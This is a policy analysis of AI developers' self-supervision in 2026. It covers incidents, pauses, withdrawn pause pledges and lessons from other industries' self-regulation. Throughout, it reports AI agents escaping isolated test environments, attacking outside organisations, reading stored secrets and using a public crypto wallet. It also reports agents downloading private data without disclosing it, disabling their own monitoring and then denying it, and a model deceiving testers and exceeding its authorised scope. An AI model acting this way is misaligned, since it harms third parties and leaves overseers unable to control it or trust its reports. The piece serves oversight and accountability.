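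Changing the instructions and software around a model can suppress such a tendency without removing it. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that using those from its commercial coding product could cut a model's tendency to attack out-of-scope systems more than a hundredfold. If the number of attackers fell a hundredfold, 700 would become seven. The real effect is hard to predict because agents recruited one another and a single agent had set up the main message board.

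Configuration is usually quicker to fix than a model's tendencies. OpenAI disabled ExploitGym within about a day of the alert on 19 July. To change the tendency, it plans to penalise unsafe behaviour in more training tasks and to add examples of agents behaving safely to pretraining. The second measure resembles methods researchers have tested on small models, but OpenAI has not shown how much it would reduce this kind of behaviour.

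The same distinction applies to Anthropic's incidents. On 30 July the company disclosed that Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cyber tests, in incidents going back to April. The misconfiguration explains how the models could reach those organisations, but not why they attacked them.

### Months before anyone was told

The Hugging Face attack came to light quickly because the victim noticed it. Other incidents took much longer to emerge. On 18 June an OpenAI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event.

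OpenAI took between 44 and 74 days to discover the access, depending on when in August it did so, and then another 10 to 40 days to tell the government. The first delay was a failure of monitoring. OpenAI may have needed some of the second to confirm what had happened, but no outside body set a deadline for reporting.

OpenAI later published four more cases from June. According to Financiarul, the company discovered three of them only in August or September. In one, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet and used it to buy something it needed for its task. The model considered whether it had permission and concluded that it could use the wallet because its details were public. In another, a model went from searching for public information to changing an organisation's internal system. It downloaded 147,451 rows of private data and did not tell its evaluators.

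An automated check on whether an answer is correct can easily miss how the agent got it. In a third case, a model took 24 years of data on hospital beds from a government website after the site had blocked its first request. Another AI model marked some of its answers right and others wrong, but did not consistently flag the unauthorised access.

Outside testers also had incidents. Some involved Meta and Google models and occurred during tests run by Irregular, a security company. AISI, the UK government's testing body, had an incident in July while running cyber tests with live internet access. METR cites AISI's report as evidence that agents built on other companies' models also improvise message boards.

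In these cases the developer trained the model, but someone else was responsible for the limits of the test. A developer that hires a tester still needs to know whether the test environment is secure, and a public inspector needs containment at least as good as a company's. When AISI later tested GPT-6 Astra, it used simulated tools that could not affect real systems.

### Problems that internal checks caught

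On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run escaped its isolated environment and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's own monitoring detected this without an outside report, and staff stopped the run. This is the best example from these months of self-supervision working. OpenAI then paused other work on its most capable models.

OpenAI still responded more slowly than its new rules suggest it should have. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI detected the behaviour within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. In August OpenAI had set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of finding worrying activity. For serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes.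 If the allegation is correct and the alert counted as serious, OpenAI took about twice the one hour these rules allow.

OpenAI responded faster with each incident from June to September. In June, staff did not stop the run at all. In July, the alert about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems came at 12:03 UTC on the 19th, and staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security-monitoring tool. In September, the response took about two hours. Three cases are too few to establish a trend, but the improvement fits the changes OpenAI describes.

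Agents can also interfere with monitoring. In early October, OpenAI reported that two agents had weakened its monitoring during ordinary coding work and that one of them then denied it, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

The table compares the incidents for which the delays are clearest.

| Incident | Constraint that should have prevented it | Who found it | When others learned of it | What the developer changed |
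|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models' breaches, from April | Correct set-up of cyber tests | Disclosed by Anthropic | Public: 3 to 4 months after the earliest breach | Added a misconfigured exercise to its pre-release tests |
| Medicare portal, 18 June | Limits on agents' access to outside systems | OpenAI, in August | Australian government: 84 days | Reviewed past model activity and strengthened research safeguards |
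| Cryptocurrency payment, 26 June | Limits on using other people's accounts | OpenAI, in September | Public: more than 2 months | Strengthened its security controls |
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Isolation from the internet | Hugging Face, by 13 July | Public: 5 days for the attack, 10 for OpenAI's role | Tightened isolation, extended monitoring and set rules for stopping runs |
| Training run, 20 September | Isolation from the internet | OpenAI, reportedly within minutes | Public: within 5 days | Stopped the run and paused other work |

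### Investigators who can compel an answer

In early August, soon after the Hugging Face attack, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena on 24 August (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California served its own subpoena in October and sued OpenAI on 16 November, claiming that the company had created a public nuisance and misled people about the safety of its testing.

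California's complaint alleges that OpenAI publicly reported 27 cases in which it lost control of its agents, but told the state's investigators of more than 80, a figure that no voluntary report had given. If both figures count the same kind of event, the public knew about a third of them at most. The larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that OpenAI itself reported these cases and that no court has ruled on the claims.

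An OpenAI spokesperson said the lawsuit seemed to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The incidents at other companies partly support this reply, but they do not excuse the delays or the June decision to let the run continue. California was also examining Anthropic in September, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

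On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, confirmed that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, as Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). If the FTC obtains the same kinds of records from each company, it could compare how they supervise their agents. Readers can't make that comparison from the case reports, because each company decides what to publish about itself.

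### Why the incidents do not give a failure rate

The Hugging Face attack shows that agents can get past a developer's isolation and coordinate against an outside company. The failure rate cannot be calculated without the number of runs in which this could have happened, which OpenAI has not published.

Even in the Hugging Face case, where the approximate number of agents is known, the figures are easy to misread because the agents did not act independently. METR says OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If that means between 20,000 and 100,000, between 1 and 6 per cent of them used the main message board. The 700 attackers found the board, read one another's messages and joined the same attack, so for estimating risk they are closer to one event than to 700 separate ones. A different set of exercises might have led to no attack, or to a larger one.

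The number of reported incidents also depends on how hard a company looks. OpenAI found several of the June cases only because it went back through old records after July. Suppose two companies each had 100 incidents, and one reviewed enough of its records to find 80 while the other found ten. If both published everything they found, the more careful company would look eight times worse. A company that expects to be judged on the count has a reason to search less, or to publish less of what it finds.

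Reporting rules could reduce this problem. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and identifies seven features that designers have to settle, including who submits and receives reports, whether near misses count, and whether anyone enforces the duty to report. AI companies made most of those choices for themselves in 2026. A common rule would make their counts easier to compare, but it would not reveal incidents that a company had failed to notice. Those would be found only if someone else searched the records or the victim noticed, as Hugging Face did.

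## Case reports: developers that held back, and pledges they withdrew

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all said they had stopped or delayed some of their own work for safety reasons, so developers do sometimes restrain themselves. How strong each case is as evidence depends on what triggered the restraint, what the company gave up and what it kept doing. It also depends on who could verify the restraint, what ended it and whether a rival did the work instead.

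### Holding back a finished model

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion weights, but published only a much smaller version because it feared people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full one in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two graduate students had already published a replica of about the same size in August. OpenAI gave up little by waiting, because it had no product to sell. Nobody knows whether the delay prevented any harm.

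In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations. The model was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic wanted defenders to repair their systems first. It gave up general sales but kept using the model.

Outsiders can easily verify that a company is withholding a model from release, because they know whether they can buy or download it, but they cannot see whether a company has stopped training one.

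### OpenAI's August pause

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI said it was slowing down because of the July attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework.

Right after the attack, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models planned for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and evaluations continued. Astra work that met the new security rules also continued.

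OpenAI said that the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. It said its new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. With a fixed supply of chips, this would reduce the monitored activity by about 17 per cent all year (1 − 1/1.2), whereas two weeks without training is about 4 per cent of a year. The permanent safeguard may therefore take up more of OpenAI's computing capacity than the pause did, although the overhead applies only to running models, which accounts for just part of the computing power used to train them.

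OpenAI's framework already required a halt at the Critical level, so the August pause is some evidence that such a promise can affect what a developer does. The evidence is weak because the attack alone could have led OpenAI to stop.

OpenAI itself decided when to end its restraint. It had told reporters earlier in August that it was pausing some work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but it described the two-week pause only in the past tense. It restarted the largest run on 28 August. Four days later, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the Critical level, and it began the release that week. When announcing the pause, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also spoke of an urgent need to prepare for similar advances at other developers.

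### The September pause and its unannounced end

OpenAI's next pause was broader. The company stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models after an agent in a training run got past its internet restrictions on 20 September, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after pausing both, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It did not disclose this until 23 October, so for three weeks anyone relying on its announcements would have believed that the training was still paused.

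Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environment. They found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own set-up, which let them escape their isolated environments and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these problems and reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This is a modest standard because it doesn't rule out routes that take more skill.

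Outside checks gave limited reassurance. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research published a pilot review, carried out earlier in the year, that found several further weaknesses. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

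In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI said that the pause had come "at a real competitive cost" and that it had acted without knowing what standards its rivals were applying. It is hard to judge how much ground OpenAI lost by pausing. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on 11 September that OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company with that shortage can use at least some idle training chips to serve customers. This may have offset some of the competitive harm from the pause, though the shortage doesn't explain why the pause began when it did.

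### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, with training still paused, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, in October. Of the 2026 cases, this one comes closest to what a safety framework is supposed to achieve. The agent that escaped on 20 September ran on a different model, so OpenAI based this decision on its own tests of a product that was close to launch.

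Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests it carried on with a task without asking permission, or used outside tools and services when that was risky. It also gave testers false accounts of what it had done, and deceived them more often than its predecessor did.

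The model was better than GPT-6 Astra in other respects. Digital Trends reported that it wrote better, handled complex jobs by itself and showed less "model laziness", a tendency to give up when a task gets hard. Jain described a trade-off between these gains and the failures. OpenAI wanted a model that keeps trying when a task is difficult but stops when it reaches a limit on what it may do, and training that encourages persistence can also make a model less likely to stop at those limits.

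OpenAI plans to use the same base model for later GPT-6 models, look for the root cause of the failures and reward the correct behaviour in further reinforcement learning, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. It therefore gave up less than the cancelled release might suggest, because it kept the results of pretraining, the largest stage of the work. The plan depends on post-training being able to remove the fault. If the deception comes from the base model, reusing that model could pass the problem on to every successor.

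OpenAI filled the gap with its own models, so no rival had to. Customers still had GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol within days. By November, it was reporting alignment results for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Jain's published remarks did not include scores or the passing threshold. Outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra missed it narrowly or badly, or whether GPT-6 Astra, which attacked outside targets in a British government simulation, would have passed. OpenAI also had other reasons for caution. A Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue agents, and Florida's attorney general had been suing the company since June. If those pressures affected the decision, it is better evidence for the value of outside scrutiny than for OpenAI's ability to restrain itself.

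### Delays at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic said at the end of August that it had halted external cyber evaluations after its models broke into real organisations during such tests. It had also paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. In September Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, but suggested that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. Both accounts come from the companies, and neither company said much about what it lost through the delay.

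On 30 November, Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next generation of models from November to January. Amodei (2026) described the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* as one of several voluntary steps. The company wants the time to protect the new model's weights and improve its alignment, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January.

Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve, and is moving more than 100 additional staff to safety and security work, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at improving later models.

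Amodei said that no incident prompted the delay, which makes it unusual among these cases. But weeks earlier the company had said that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, which may have contributed to the delay.

Amodei wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. METR had also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that rate, a six-week delay forgoes as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have a year earlier. Rivals have not obviously slowed down in response. Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models the day before the announcement.

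The delay came 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, and it is the first real evidence on whether a listed Anthropic would slow down alone. Zvi Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that it would not, but this time it acted first. The shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day of the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, although one day's trading cannot show what investors thought of it. Outsiders also have only Anthropic's word that it was otherwise ready to start training in November.

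### How the pause pledges changed

Nothing in Anthropic's current policy obliged it to wait for January, because the company had given up its firmest promise to pause in February. It had made that promise in 2023, when it published its first Responsible Scaling Policy. It undertook to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety measures fell behind. The circumstances in which Anthropic and OpenAI may relax such rules have since become much more ordinary:

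| Policy | Main rule | When the company may relax it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Pause training or delay release if safeguards fall behind | An extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI recklessly towards catastrophe |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Apply the required safeguards at each capability threshold, or hold back | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so creates a serious risk |
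| Anthropic, February 2026 | Delay development if safeguards are inadequate | Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Do not release a model whose risk stays above "medium" after safeguards | No exception for rivals' conduct |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Put specified safeguards in place before releasing a "High" capability model | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |

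Anthropic argued in February that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because developers with weaker protections would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The students' copy of GPT-2 gives this argument weight, since it shows that one company's delay may achieve little when others can build the same thing.

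But the new condition, which the Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised, removes Anthropic's promise when a competitor is close behind, which is when a developer is most tempted to cut corners and the promise is most needed. A developer with a long lead loses little by pausing and hardly needs a pledge to do so. If American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei says, the condition for a binding pause may seldom be met. Anthropic also judges for itself whether its lead is significant.

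OpenAI's exception is narrower in that it applies only after a rival has released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, whereas Anthropic's applies even if the competitor close behind is just as careful. OpenAI must also stay more protective than the rival. If every developer followed that rule, they could not keep weakening their safeguards in response to one another indefinitely, because two companies cannot each be more protective than the other. But a single developer without such a rule could still lead all the others to weaken their safeguards to just above its own level.

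OpenAI said in August that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current Preparedness Framework, and that it would revise the framework to cover training as well as release. OpenAI will decide whether the revision tightens or loosens the rules, and outsiders will soon be able to compare the new text with the current one.

### Why the companies asked for coordination

On 9 September, Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) described OpenAI's appeals for an industry-wide slowdown in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Two days later, reports emerged that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had used a staff meeting to discuss a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals. AI company employees also called for coordination in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier".

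In the first part of his essay, published on 12 September, Amodei proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace of AI together, and that the United States seek a safety agreement with China while keeping its export controls. Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported him, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. Critics repeated the objection that regulation favours established companies.

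An example with invented numbers shows why a developer might want its competitors to slow down too. Suppose three developers each run a 1 per cent risk of causing a disaster this year, and each could halve its own risk by going more slowly. If they all carry on at full speed, the total risk is about 3 per cent. If one slows down, the total falls to about 2.5 per cent, but only that company loses ground commercially. If all three slow down, it falls to about 1.5 per cent and none of them loses ground to the others. Slowing down alone still helps, but it would help less if customers and researchers moved to the two faster companies.

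By asking for coordination, the companies concede that acting alone will fall short of what they think is needed. In his essay, Amodei calls for a law imposing a wait of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model can help improve its successors. Anthropic's voluntary wait is 14 days, although he calls it an experiment that may grow longer. He also wants government to block the training or release of models that pass certain thresholds without matching gains in safety. Until February, Anthropic had promised to do something close to this on its own.

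OpenAI has similarly admitted that the industry has not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. It wants international standards, partly to solve what it calls collective action problems, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*.

Such appeals are easy to make, and a company can cite the lack of an agreement as a reason to carry on. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, tested OpenAI's sincerity by asking a state court to stop it from training new models without independent oversight, and he invited Altman to join the request. The test was somewhat unfair, because an order against OpenAI alone would leave its competitors free to continue, which is the situation Altman wants to avoid. Amodei's demand for legislation is easier to take seriously because Anthropic slowed down before any law required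 it to.

### Restraint and failures that nobody sees

Publicly known cases are a poor sample of how developers behave. A company may drop a risky project early and never mention it, or mention it only later. OpenAI paused internal use of one model that kept looking for ways around its restrictions, and disclosed the pause after it had ended. Announcing a delay can reveal a flaw to attackers or prompt questions from a prosecutor, so some restraint probably stays secret.

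Companies can also benefit from announcing their restraint. Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of its reputation for responsible practices. A developer therefore has some reason to present a delay as a safety measure even if the data centre was late or the model was not good enough to sell, and from outside such a delay looks the same as one made for safety.

The opposite error, releasing a model that should have been stopped, is harder to detect. Suppose five of the models a developer plans to release in a year are too dangerous to launch. It stops two and announces both decisions. The public sees two good decisions and no bad ones, but the company has caught only 40 per cent of the dangerous models. The public learns about the other three only if they cause visible harm or an outside tester finds the danger. To estimate the share a developer actually stops, an investigator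 would need internal records of the launches that went ahead, including any objections from safety staff that managers overruled.

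## Self-supervision under outside checks: other industries and the first AI arrangements

Only AI developers hold the records that would show how often they miss or overrule a danger. By contrast, when American chemical companies promised to police themselves in 1989, they already had to report each site's toxic emissions to the government every year. Researchers could use those reports to compare the promise with the results.

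### A code of conduct without penalties

The chemical industry created its Responsible Care programme after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Members of the main trade association had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required members to keep reducing waste but did not specify by how much. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. A decade later, the association had still not expelled any member for failing to meet the codes.

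*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a 2000 study by King and Lenox, compared members with non-members from 1987 to 1996. The data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated the normal emissions for a facility of each size and type, and scored each facility on how far its actual emissions were above or below that estimate.

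Suppose, with invented numbers, that a typical plant with 200 workers in some industry emits 10,000 weighted pounds a year, and that another plant of that size in the same industry emits 14,000, or 4,000 more than expected. The next year it emits 12,000 and the typical figure falls to 9,000, so it is now 3,000 above. It has cut its emissions by 2,000 but improved by only 1,000 relative to similar plants.

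By this relative measure, members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, partly because the estimate then depends only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. They therefore warned against claiming strongly that the programme had made members worse, but were more confident that it had not made them improve faster.

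Members of the programme improved no faster after 1990 than before. The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, and its rate of improvement rose after 1990, but the acceleration came from non-members. A before-and-after study of members alone would have found steady progress and might have credited the programme with it. Researchers who score AI companies' promises do not yet have a comparison group like the non-members.

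Large and well-known firms were more likely to join, as one would expect of companies with reputations to protect, and so were firms that polluted more than similar ones. Bad performers can join a scheme to hide among good ones, which economists call adverse selection. Any member can also adopt the rules on paper but not follow them, which they call moral hazard. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) adds free riding, since the whole industry shares the damage when one company fails. *Policing Pollution* (Cunningham, 1994), a report for Australia's Criminology Research Council, had already found collective action problems in the programme.

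The American result has limits. Members may have reported their emissions more accurately, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The study also measured routine emissions rather than accidents, which are closer to what people fear from AI. The industry later changed the programme, replacing the old codes and adding a mandatory security programme with third-party verification by 2002, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

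### Peer inspection with a regulator behind it

American nuclear operators also regulated themselves to protect a shared reputation, with better results. A presidential panel recommended creating the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979, as Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) recounts. INPO inspects and rates each plant, using teams that include staff from other plants, and the chief executives of the other companies hear the rating. The industry's mutual insurer considers the ratings when it sets premiums, so a poor rating can raise a plant's premiums.

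The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a government agency, can also close a plant. INPO keeps its reports confidential, but King and Lenox note that it twice gave the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the agency ordered a shutdown. They cite the scholar Joseph Rees, who judged INPO highly successful and called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". He also pointed out that there were few operators and that regulation had reduced competition between them. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so nobody can say how much of the later improvement was due to INPO.

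In the securities industry, a private body has legal powers over firms. Most American brokerages that deal with the public must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which members fund through fees. FINRA writes rules, examines firms, fines them and can bar people from the business. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves its rules and can overturn its penalties. In 2024, at an early stage of a lawsuit, a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling one brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

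Even this arrangement has missed fraud. FINRA received several warnings that Allen Stanford's certificates of deposit might be fraudulent, years before the authorities stopped his scheme, which cost investors billions of dollars. An inspector with legal powers and a regulator above it still has to follow up on warnings, which OpenAI's staff failed to do with the alert of 27 June.

Antitrust law also weakens voluntary associations because, as King and Lenox explain, it often limits the penalties that competitors may impose on one another. FINRA mostly avoids this problem, but AI companies that agreed among themselves to punish a member for training too fast would face it, which is one reason for them to want a government behind any agreement.

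### What went wrong at Boeing

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had more power over Boeing than any government has over an AI developer, because no airliner can carry passengers without the agency's approval. The FAA still certified the Boeing 737 MAX, and two crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people (House Transportation Committee, *Nearly One Year After Launching Its Boeing 737 MAX Investigation*, 2020).

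The FAA has too few engineers to check a new airliner alone, so it delegates part of the work to the manufacturer. Boeing employees examined Boeing's designs on the agency's behalf. According to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020), investigators found that in some cases these employees did not alert the agency to potential safety problems, and that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". Boeing was under pressure to cut costs and keep to its schedule because it was competing with Airbus.

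The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blames Boeing's engineering assumptions and secrecy as well as "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, which supported their case for changing the law. The committee's chairman complained that the aircraft was "compliant and not safe", Good Morning America reported. The FAA had checked whether the aircraft met the rules, and that check had not revealed the fault.

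Delegation had a good reputation before the crashes. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied other dangerous industries after the 2010 spill, praised the FAA's use of engineers employed by Boeing as a good way for industry and government to share experts. Major accidents had fallen from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991, even though airlines were flying 10 to 20 times as much, so the accident rate per flight had fallen by a factor of roughly 30 to 65. Much of this improvement came from better engines and navigation, but conflicts of interest did not prevent it.

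The delegation had changed, however. The FAA had given authority individually to the engineers whom the commission praised. It later authorised the company instead, and Boeing managed the unit that acted for the agency. An employee who found a problem then depended more on the company whose schedule the problem would delay.

The US Navy solved a similar problem inside a single organisation. Between 1915 and 1963 it lost a submarine about every three years to causes other than combat. After the *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, it set up SUBSAFE, which separates three kinds of authority. Programme managers control cost and schedule but may choose only from designs that a technical authority has approved, and a separate safety authority enforces the rules. By the time of the commission's report, the Navy had never lost a submarine certified under SUBSAFE.

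The Navy's submarine certification is the best case for internal constraint in any of these industries. It works partly because the people who want the submarine finished cannot overrule the people who certify it. At OpenAI, by contrast, the chief executive appoints the safety panel and can make decisions without hearing from it. The Navy also does not sell submarines, so its safety authority does not have to resist pressure to launch for revenue.

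### Which conditions AI developers meet

Andrew King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective schemes have three things in common: pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, impartial evaluation (often by third parties), and a way to change the rules as the scheme grows. The table compares the cases on the conditions that vary most.

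| | Who inspects | What happens to a company that fails | Who can compel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | The company itself | An offer of help | Nobody, for the code itself |
| INPO | Staff from INPO and other plants | Embarrassment before peers, dearer insurance | The NRC, by closing the plant |
| FINRA | FINRA's examiners | Fines, suspension or expulsion | FINRA, under the SEC |
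| Boeing before the crashes | Boeing staff acting for the FAA | No certificate | The FAA, which gave way |
| White House AI accord, 2026 | An internal team and an auditor the company hires | Nothing specified | Nobody |

AI developers meet some of the conditions that helped INPO. Only a few companies build the most capable models, so they can watch one another more easily than 1,500 chemical firms could. They also share a reputation. But AI developers compete intensely, while nuclear operators seldom took customers from one another. Also, no AI insurer bases its premiums on a safety rating, as the nuclear insurer does.

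In other respects AI is unlike any of these industries. Unlike a reactor, an AI model can behave better when an inspector is watching, and its design can change from week to week. Chemical plants and aircraft also fail in ways that outsiders can see, and each industry learned from accidents that it survived. An AI developer can use its most dangerous model for months without the public knowing it exists. The industries that improved took decades, so even an exact copy of INPO might bring improvement too slowly.

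### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of its text. Each company promised four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from getting into other systems
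- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them

The first layer covers training as well as release. This improves on promises that apply only when a product goes on sale, because harm can occur earlier, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. The fourth layer could also help with a failure that occurred at OpenAI, where leaders did not know what their staff had seen, but only if the committee hears from staff directly.

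Like the 2023 commitments to the White House, the accord is voluntary. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. According to a commentary in the National Law Review, the accord sets no qualifications for auditors, no test of their independence and no audit methods. It does not require anyone to publish the results, and it does not specify what the board committee must do about a serious finding. No agency supervises the companies, and there is no penalty for ignoring the accord.

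Avani Desai, whose firm Schellman sells AI assurance, makes a similar complaint in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026). She points out that two developers could keep the same promise through audits of very different quality. An auditor might accept a narrow scope or check controls it had helped to design. She wants minimum qualifications, published methods and disclosure of commercial ties. Stricter standards would bring business to accredited firms like hers, but the gaps she describes are visible in the text.

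Administration officials met the signatories on 3 December, and some deadlines followed. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they would implement the controls by 31 December. They committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the same day. The main parts of the accord were therefore still promises at the time of the meeting. The public will soon be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor, but it will not learn what the auditor found unless someone publishes it.

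The accord suggests that it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says that a new federal task force has 120 days from early October to produce a wider report on AI's risks and opportunities. In June, the president had ordered a voluntary scheme for government scrutiny of models before release. Neither the task force nor the scheme gives officials the power to stop a release.

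### Evaluators inside the company, safety cases and shared standards

Anthropic has promised to go further than the accord by admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with continuing access to its systems. The closest parallel is in nuclear power, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps its own inspectors at the plants.

Continuing access would help with a problem METR had at OpenAI, where the first batch of transcripts was small and the company had selected it. Someone who already had access could look at ordinary activity before anything went wrong, and might have questioned the decision to let the June test run continue.

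An embedded evaluator's independence depends on the terms of the arrangement. NRC inspectors have a legal right of access and answer to the agency. An evaluator invited by a developer can lose access by being difficult, and after a year of working alongside the developer's staff may come to see their decisions as reasonable. The arrangement would be much stronger if the evaluator could choose what to examine and report to the board or a regulator without the company's permission, and if the company could not end the arrangement at short notice.

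OpenAI has proposed that developers prepare a safety case before a large training run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. It puts the burden on the company to explain why it expects no disaster, rather than on an inspector to find a violation, as an ordinary rule does.

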